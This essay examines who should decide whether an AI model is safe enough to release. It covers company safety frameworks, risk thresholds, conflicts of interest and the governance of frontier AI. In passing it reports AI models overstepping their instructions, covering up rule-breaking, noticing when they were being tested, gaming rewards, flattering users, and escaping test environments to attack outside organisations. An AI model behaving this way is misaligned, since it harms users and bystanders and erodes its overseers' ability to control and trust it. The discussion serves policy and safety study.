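# Who decides when an AI system is aligned enough to deploy

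## What is decided when an AI system is released, and who could decide it?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims that its makers and users intend. The system is usually built around a model, a very large program that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by an engineer. The developer, the company that trains the model, therefore cannot predict its behaviour just by inspecting it. Developers train the model, test it, and train it again when they find behaviour they did not want. Nobody has shown a model to be perfectly aligned before its release, so someone has to decide when the remaining faults are tolerable.

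A system is *aligned enough* for a given use when someone judges that it pursues its intended aims reliably enough that the remaining risk of failure is acceptable. A model that occasionally invents a citation may be acceptable for drafting emails but not for prescribing drugs. A developer, a government, an outside tester and a hospital could also reach different judgments from the same results.

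### The forms deployment takes

Deployment means putting a model to real use. In internal deployment, only the developer's staff use the model, whether or not outsiders get it later. In limited access, the developer lets selected outside organisations use it. In a public release, anyone with an account can use the model, but it still runs on computers the developer controls, so the developer can monitor it, change it or switch it off.

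A developer that publishes open weights gives up that control. The weights are the numbers that training produced, and anyone who downloads them can run the model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can then withdraw every copy or ensure that every copy receives safety updates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that users can remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

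A single model can pass through several of these forms, with a separate decision at each. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the US company Anthropic's published account of testing the model, also describes its release process. Early signs in training suggested unusually strong abilities, so Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use an early version widely, the first time it had done so. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February. Testing then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

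The decision to deploy internally turned out to be the less sound one. Staff saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked the model to end a single evaluation job, and it ended similar jobs for every user. Anthropic conceded that it had not known how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them internally.

People now openly disagree about the internal use of AI models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources and reported that many employees doubt their companies can safely release their strongest models. Some people at the two companies and in the wider research community want to keep these models for internal use. Others want to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't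 make it safe."

### Why tests cannot settle the question

A good test estimates how often a model will fail. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) shows roughly how accurate such estimates can be. The OpenAI team took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the final reply, and had an unreleased model write a new one. An AI grader then counted misbehaviour in 20 categories. After release, the team ran the same count on real traffic and compared the results.

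The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones. For behaviours whose frequency changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. But the team predicted that GPT-5.4 would show "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. On average, the method did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

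Even perfect estimates would not settle whether to deploy a system. A rate of 35 in 100,000 might be acceptable for a homework helper but intolerable for a system that sets drug doses. The decision also requires a *bar*, the level of evidence or safety that a system must reach before anyone may deploy it.

Older industries have limits on acceptable risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) cites a survey of the limits that various industries and countries place on an accident that kills 1,000 people. The acceptable yearly probability ranged from one in a million down to one in 100 billion. Some of that range surely reflects differences between the activities, since the right limit depends on what an activity is worth and to whom. The same paper lists the judgements involved in setting a limit, such as how much to value a human life or future generations, and notes that AI companies already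 make them implicitly whenever they deploy a system.

The evidence is also weaker than in the ideal case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance on tests before deployment does not reliably predict real-world risk. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview, it found signs in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested. Whoever sets the standard for release must therefore also decide how much uncertainty to accept. Waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to risk in the meantime, but acting early may entrench rules that do not work.

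### Four powers

People often talk about "the decision to release" as if it were one act. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, divide risk management into stages, and for a release these come down to four powers:

1. Setting the bar.
2. Gathering the evidence, by testing the model and modelling how it could cause harm.
3. Judging whether the evidence meets the bar.
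4. Stopping the system before release, or recalling it afterwards.

Different bodies can hold these four powers. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Its standard for failures that would prevent a safe landing is one in a billion per flight-hour. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic held all four powers, although outside groups, including government organisations, supplied some of the evidence. Developers usually set the bar for a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) in their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks they test for and how they will respond.

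The powers can still depend on one another after they are split up. A government that has full authority to block a release but can see only the developer's test results depends on the developer for its judgement. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* identifies a related trade-off. A threshold fixed in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but it also rewards the company for producing low risk estimates. The fourth power can disappear altogether, because no one can recall a model once its developer has published the weights, whatever the law provides.

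### The break-even rule

A little arithmetic shows why it matters who sets the bar. Suppose a deployment can end in two ways. Success brings a benefit B and failure brings a harm H, in the same units, and the chance of failure is p. The expected result of deploying is then

(1 − p) × B − p × H.

Not deploying brings zero. Deploying is the better bet when (1 − p) × B is larger than p × H. Adding p × B to both sides gives B > p × (B + H), and so

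p < B / (B + H).

When p equals B / (B + H), the two choices come out even.

Suppose, for example, a model would bring society a benefit of 10 if it works and a harm of 10,000 if it fails. Release then makes sense only if the chance of failure is below 10 / 10,010, or about 0.1%.

The developer's stakes are different. It might receive 5 of the 10 in benefit as revenue, while customers get the rest. If the model fails, the developer might bear 50 of the 10,000 in harm, through lawsuits and lost business, and other people would bear the remaining 9,950. Its break-even probability of failure is 5 / 55, or about 9%.

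If a model has a 5% chance of failure, the developer expects to gain 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 50 = 2.25, while society as a whole expects to lose 490.5. Even an honest, careful developer that believes the same test results as everyone else can still accept a chance of failure up to about 90 times too high, because it receives half of the benefit but bears only half of one percent of the harm. If it bore half of the harm (5,000), its break-even point would fall to society's 0.1%.

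Medicine has long had a version of this rule. *The threshold model revisited* presents the classic model of Pauker and Kassirer, which finds the probability of disease at which a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, write that probability as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the doctor should treat when the chance of disease exceeds 10%. Put as a break-even rule, the doctor accepts up to a 90% chance of treating someone who is not ill. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria on fairly weak suspicion, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before starting chemotherapy. *Rational decision making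 in medicine* describes the threshold as a link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and a yes-or-no choice, and a threshold for AI release does the same.

Djulbegovic and colleagues tested whether people decide this way by giving hypothetical cases to 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians. Fewer chose to treat as the ratio of benefit to harm fell, as the expected-value rule predicts. But a model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret fitted their choices better than the rule alone.

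### What the rule leaves out

The p in the rule is the chance that a whole deployment goes badly wrong, but tests mostly measure the rate of failure per conversation or per task. p can be high even when that rate is low. If a disastrous failure happens independently once in a million conversations, a million conversations carry a 63% chance of at least one. Anthropic found clear cover-ups of rule-breaking by early versions of Mythos Preview in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts, but that rate alone doesn't show whether p is below any particular bar. Estimates can also be badly wrong. If the estimated chance of failure is 0.01% and the estimate is 21 times too low, the true chance is 0.21%, which is over society's bar in the example. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a larger safety margin for more serious and irreversible harms.

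The rule also treats a large, rare loss and a small, frequent one as equal if their averages match. Some regulators reject this. The Dutch nuclear regulator requires an accident that kills ten times as many people to be 100 times less likely, while matching the averages would require only ten times. Applying the rule also requires putting B and H on a single scale, and nobody has a good way to weigh scientific advances against discrimination. Finally, the rule adds up gains and losses across people, so a customer's gain can cancel the loss of a bystander, someone exposed to the system's failures who neither runs it nor uses it. The rule doesn't address the moral question of whether a developer may impose that risk without the bystander's agreement.

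p, B and H are also not independent. Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on essentially every measure, but also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It explained this by comparing the model to a seasoned mountain guide, whose clients may end up in more danger than a careless novice's because they hire the guide for harder climbs. Similarly, people give a more capable model bigger tasks and watch it less. p also may not improve with each new model. In behavioural tests, Anthropic rated a later model, Claude Mythos 5, slightly behind Mythos Preview and found that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

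Finally, the alternative to release rarely has a net value of zero. A developer can wait and gather more evidence, keep the model in-house (which has its own risks), or narrow its use. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview's defensive value justified the risks of releasing it to a few partners, and urged them not to use it where a reckless action would be hard to reverse. In terms of the rule, Anthropic was trying to reduce H because it could not reduce p to zero.

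### Who could decide

Today, developers usually decide whether to release a model, since they have it first and know it best. Governments can take over the decision by law, and some test models themselves. Outside assessors test models or examine developers' safety practices. They mostly supply evidence, though a law could also give them a veto. Operators, the organisations that run someone else's model in their own service or work, decide again for each use, so a hospital can turn down a model that its developer has released. Users and bystanders would bear much of any harm but rarely have a say beforehand. The public could set the acceptable level of risk through elected bodies, or through the panels that some researchers propose.

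Five tests help compare the possible deciders. Competence is the ability to understand the evidence and notice what is missing from it. Independence means not benefiting from approval. Accountability means having to answer to someone for a bad decision and facing consequences for it. Speed matters because new models arrive quickly. Anthropic's internal review took a day, while legislation can take years. The last test is standing, the right to speak for those at risk.

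No candidate does well on all five. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that when outsiders bear the harm, regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the threshold. But it also finds that companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. Competence mostly affects how well a decider can estimate p. Independence affects whose B and H are counted, and standing affects who may set the value of H.

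## How do AI developers set and apply their own bars?

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and by December 2025 the research group METR counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). In nine of them, the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and promises to have certain protections in place before releasing a model that reaches one.

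Three frameworks matter most because they cover the leading US models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, but OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU.

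| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned systems in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
| Main written record | Risk report every three to six months | Reports on capabilities and on safeguards | Assessment of remaining risk, plus a safety case at critical levels |
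| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An unnamed "governance function" |

### A release, step by step

A company starts by naming the risks it will look for. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, although the company kept Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's cyber abilities. When a model's main danger is not on the list, the company can rely only on its general judgement.

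Developers define their thresholds for biological weapons differently. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain a weapon and use it. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Google asks whether the model's help adds expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

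A company can still release a model that crosses a threshold, but it must show that its safeguards are good enough, and the release decision depends on that judgement. OpenAI has two levels. At "High", safeguards must be in place before release. At "Critical", where a model could create an unprecedented kind of threat, OpenAI also requires them during development.

The company then tests the model. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, so that a model should reach the threshold before it becomes dangerous. It runs a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, and repeats it for later versions only if they are meaningfully more capable. If a model reaches the threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, Google may move the threshold.

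Anthropic gave up fixed tests in October 2024, saying that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or turn out too strict. Its staff now have to argue the case instead, which has become harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like."

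If a model crosses a threshold, the company adds safeguards. To guard against biological misuse, Anthropic runs classifiers (programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers), vets the users it exempts from them, and pays outsiders who find ways around the classifiers. Google estimates the "residual risk" after such measures. It considers how well the safeguards resist attack, how wide the release will be, how often people have attempted this kind of misuse, and what people can already do with rival models. At a critical level, its staff also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google gives no figure for "acceptable" and concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

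Each of Anthropic's risk reports describes the threats, the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and then explains whether the benefits justify that risk. This is the break-even rule in words, with the developer estimating p, B and H. Anthropic doesn't publish a report with each release, but if it publicly releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model.

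After the assessment, someone at the company decides whether to go ahead. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make that decision and also judge whether the assessment is adequate. The board normally hears about it afterwards. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and leadership makes the final decision. Google's framework names only "the appropriate governance function", so outsiders cannot tell from it who was responsible for a decision.

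Finally, the company revises the framework. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them in 2026. In the policy's first year, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version extended the interval to six months. Anthropic explained that rushed tests are worse tests. That may well be true, but Anthropic itself decided to extend the deadline it had missed.

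### Two thresholds in use

In early August 2026, internal tests of Astra, an unreleased OpenAI model, showed large gains in coding and cybersecurity within a few days. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, a conclusion it had come to only the night before. OpenAI counted this uncertainty against the model, even though it had not shown that Astra was that dangerous.

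Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has been harder to apply. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing the research. "Double" means two years of progress in one. For example, if developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their methods become three times as efficient, the gain is ninefold, and two such years in one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

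In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed this definition so that the threshold is not met if AI tools are speeding up research but other factors are slowing it down enough to keep overall progress steady. In November it decided that it had met the threshold anyway. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that Anthropic issued a day apart. In a filing to investors, the company based its decision on the models it expected to build and on its overall rate of progress. In its account of testing Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that this model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements can both be true, because the filing is about a trend and the testing account is about one model. But a reader of the policy alone could hardly have predicted the company's decision.

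Crossing this threshold does not automatically require Anthropic to stop anything, except under some promises that depend on what competitors do. Its plan for this level consists mostly of stronger security, closer monitoring of its own development work, and outside review of its risk reports. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic had reserved the right to pause whenever it saw fit, and it can presumably also decide when to resume.

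### Where alignment itself has a bar

Most of these thresholds measure what a model can do rather than what it tends to do. A perfectly obedient model can therefore cross the biological threshold by helping the wrong user, while a weak model with bad tendencies may not cross any of them.

Anthropic's policy has an entry for misalignment. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that can act alone and deceive people well enough that they could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later. The developer should make a "strong argument" that these systems will not do so. It could show that they cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed, that staff monitor and restrict them, or that they lack the tendency to deceive. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will.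 It does firmly plan to report on its models' abilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall risk.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its argument on eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment throughout its behaviour that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It rates the problem "unlikely" based on two of these and "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

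Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic itself raises a possible shared weakness, that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would undermine the current tests and some of the reassurance from earlier models. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, and Claude belongs to the model family being assessed.

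Google's equivalent is a "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level. A model reaches it when it understands its own circumstances and can evade basic oversight so well that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google can then approve the model if it judges either that safeguards such as monitoring have reduced the risk enough, or that the model is very unlikely to have the harmful tendencies. The second judgement is a bar for alignment itself, though Google does not define "very unlikely".

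The three categories tracked in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are all abilities. The framework addresses misalignment mainly through safeguards, including those for internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, described this as much better than the previous version's single sentence on alignment. It also objected that OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be in the safeguards, which left the framework with little force as a commitment. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework adds risk tiers for loss of control.

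Neither Anthropic nor Google sets a maximum rate of misaligned behaviour, whereas US aviation sets one for catastrophic failures. All three AI companies set thresholds only for severe harm, so a model can mislead or manipulate people in everyday ways without coming close to any threshold.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. The new version praised poor ideas, encouraged anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is the main source for how this happened.

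During training, a model gets a reward for answers that score well, and OpenAI had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like it when others agree with them. OpenAI believes the new reward weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did a trial in which a small share of users received the new version. But some of the expert testers who had talked with the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests required for launch measured flattery, even though OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. In its account, OpenAI does not name who made the decision.

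OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. Two days later it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people were exposed to the update even in those few days.

Afterwards OpenAI said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad "personality" could block a launch on qualitative evidence alone, even if the measurements looked good. It promised to build tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small changes.

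The Preparedness Framework had little bearing on this because flattery isn't among its categories. OpenAI made the decision through its ordinary product review, where the bar for flattery was mostly unwritten. The company raised that bar quickly once it saw the damage, but it learned by exposing the public to the fault, which is reasonable only when the harm is small or reversible.

### How the frameworks score

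Two groups of researchers have graded companies' promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions.

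Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practices found among the twelve companies would have scored 54%, so a large part of the shortfall isn't due to gaps in the science.

Companies scored especially poorly on defining how much risk they will accept, with none reaching 25%. The criteria also cover whether a company consulted the public or sought guidance from regulators when it set that level, but there is little sign of either in the 2026 frameworks. Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts to comment on its draft risk reports, and Google may involve governments "where appropriate", but the public and regulators don't help choose the acceptable level in either case.

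The grades reflect what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and whether a commitment was present more than how good it was. Stelling and colleagues also graded versions that Anthropic and Google have since replaced, so the ranking may have changed. They accept that a young industry will naturally score badly against nuclear power. Their most serious criticism, which doesn't depend on the percentages, is that companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for the most important decisions, such as whether to pause, so outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept its word.

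The other study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), looked at conduct. In 2023, companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as outside testing and security. The study scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping them. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, meaning that the researchers found no public evidence. Some of those companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe, but outsiders can't check.

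### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House returned to voluntary promises on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
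2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The first layer explicitly mentions alignment, unlike most of the companies' own thresholds. But all four layers are about whether a company's controls work as intended. None sets a level of risk above which a company must hold a model back, so developers still set that level themselves.

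The accord also has no means of enforcement. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu described the accord as formalised self-regulation (*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start". Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed it as a step towards a standard for self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, 2026).

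The study of the 2023 commitments found that companies kept their promises unevenly and often disclosed too little for anyone to tell whether they had kept them. This gives some idea of what to expect from the new accord, which does include an outside auditor but does not oblige anyone to act on the auditor's findings.

### Should developers set the bar at all?

Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into. This argument has some merit. Developers see the results first and can act on them within days, as OpenAI did with Astra. They can also drop a rule that turns out to be bad. Anthropic replaced its original testing rules after about a year, but if a law had copied those rules in 2023, it might still be in force.

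In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also argues that companies copy each other's good practices, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He says that when Anthropic adopts a good practice, some job candidates choose the company because of it. He asks them to tell the firms they turned down, and says those firms then become much more interested in the practice. This is the recollection of a chief executive with a stake in the matter, but frameworks did spread from one company to twelve in little over two years. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they also became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

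Companies have only partly copied each other's safety practices, though. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for risk, while the median company scored zero. Appointing such an officer needs no scientific breakthrough, so more companies should have done it by now if competition for staff and reputation strongly influenced them.

The argument from knowledge is also weaker than it seems, because in the break-even example even a developer with accurate estimates accepted far more risk than was good for society.

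A developer can also loosen its own bar. Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI has allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. But Anthropic also declared in November that it had met its research threshold, even though it had narrowed that threshold in July and staying silent would have been easier.

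A written procedure also depends on executives heeding safety warnings. Basu recounts that on the day of the White House signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Anthropic writes in its policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Developers would still do much of the testing, but they would no longer decide for themselves whether their arguments are good enough.

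## How do a developer's interests affect its judgement?

Anthropic's suggestion that third parties should judge safety arguments makes most sense if developers judge their own arguments badly. One reason they might is that they have a great deal of money at stake.

### What a release is worth

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) put the sale at about $81 billion, or 980 million shares at $83 each. Each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each co-founder's stake is worth nearly $20 billion at the offer price, though all seven have pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

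Anthropic is also under financial pressure to release new models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. The company has to keep growing fast to pay for these commitments, and it can hardly do that without new models.

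By a rough estimate, delaying a release by a month would cost $3 billion. Revenue grew by 47% over the quarter, or about 14% a month. If that continued, the next quarter would bring in about $25 billion. If a late release set that growth back by a month, the quarter would bring in about $22 billion. The loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for the old models, and larger if they switched permanently to a rival.

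OpenAI is under similar pressure. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, expected annualised revenue to exceed $20 billion by the end of that year, while the company had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years.

Investors don't always punish a developer for caution. Four days into Anthropic's release pause, its shares stood about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026), though other news will also have affected the price. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, proposes a harder test, which is whether the people who can pause a release would still do so after the company missed a revenue target.

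### How an honest person gets it wrong

Money can distort a decision without anyone lying, because people look harder for flaws in bad news than in good news. Suppose a test flags 80% of unsafe models. When a model fails, the team looks for a bug in the test, fixes a plausible one, runs the test again and accepts a pass. If the two runs are independent, an unsafe model now passes 36% of the time (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) instead of 20%. There may be a good reason for every rerun, but the error rate still rises because the team reruns only the failures.

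Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues measured this kind of bias in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of participants the file from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sought $100,000 from a driver. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for coming close, and then the two tried to settle while their legal costs grew.

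When pairs learned their roles before reading the file, the plaintiffs' guesses were about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28% of the pairs failed to settle. When pairs read the file first, the guesses were about $7,000 apart, and 6% failed to settle. Everyone had the same file and the same bonus, so most of the bias must have arisen during the reading. An AI developer is in the same position as the first group, because it always knows its role before it reads the test results.

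People may also come to believe their slanted judgements. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (2010), Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman asked participants to value a fictional company. Some acted as the buyer or seller, and others as an auditor for one side. The auditors first reported a value, then gave a private estimate that earned a reward if it matched the view of impartial experts. Even the private estimates leaned towards the client. In an earlier article on this research, *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (2002), Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore put the gap between the two sides' auditors at about 30%. They also described a study in which 139 professional auditors judged ambiguous accounts. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were about 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for an outside investor.

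An obvious remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Participants earned money for accurately guessing the value of jars of coins they saw briefly from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the participant's guess was accurate, and others when it was high.

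| Adviser's position | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| Conflict, hidden | about $20 | about $17 |
| Conflict, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But their advisers had raised it by $4, perhaps because they expected the discount or felt that the warning entitled them to exaggerate. Disclosure left the advisers better off and the guessers worse off.

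These percentages won't transfer to AI companies. Many of the participants were students playing briefly for small sums, whereas AI companies employ experts who argue with each other and whose careers would suffer if a model failed badly. I still expect the bias to run in the same direction, because ambiguous evidence strengthens it and the evidence about frontier models is very ambiguous.

Professional training did not protect the auditors either. METR later found that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This fits the pattern, though one case is not enough to establish the cause. Anthropic and OpenAI have also made decisions against their own interests. For example, OpenAI counted its uncertainty about Astra against the model.

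The disclosure experiment applies least well to AI developers. Its advisers could inflate a number at will, while outside experts can check at least parts of a developer's risk report. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) also found that advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest were more likely to avoid them when they could. But a developer can't avoid its conflict of interest as long as it sells the model it is judging.

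One countermeasure takes little effort. In a 1997 follow-up to the lawsuit experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked some participants to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of the pairs who did this failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. A developer could similarly have the team that wants a release write the best case against it.

### Warnings inside OpenAI

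Two OpenAI employees raised concerns in emails that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times story that Business Standard reprinted as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives dismissed the warnings, answering that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that the company added no security measures. Its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI start-up Hugging Face and other organisations.

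*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, includes OpenAI's response. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts at once when outside researchers report vulnerabilities. Pusateri conceded that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

This differs from the bias in the experiments. The executives apparently saw that speed and monitoring conflicted, and they chose speed. Bias could still have affected how dangerous they thought that choice was. The story relies on emails and unnamed employees, and any large company receives warnings about problems that never occur. But the executives gave the release date as their reason, not a judgement that the employees were wrong.

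Some OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. But deadlines at OpenAI can't fully explain the escapes, since Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar ones.

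### Who inside the company can say no?

Companies have several internal arrangements that might resist this pressure.

| Arrangement | Who appoints its members | Can it stop a release? | Has it publicly done so? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Only through the directors it elects | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its own board | Through the company directors it appoints | No |
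| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board | Yes | No; its chair would not say whether it has in private |
| Board committee under the Joint Commitment | The company's board | The accord gives it no veto | No |
| Staff equity rules | Not applicable | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Not applicable | No | No |

Anthropic's Trust has a single special share, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing for investors, describes the trustees as financially disinterested. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing also denies them authority over daily management and strategy. A trustee who objected to a release would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive. Since the board normally hears about a release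 only afterwards, the objection would probably come too late.

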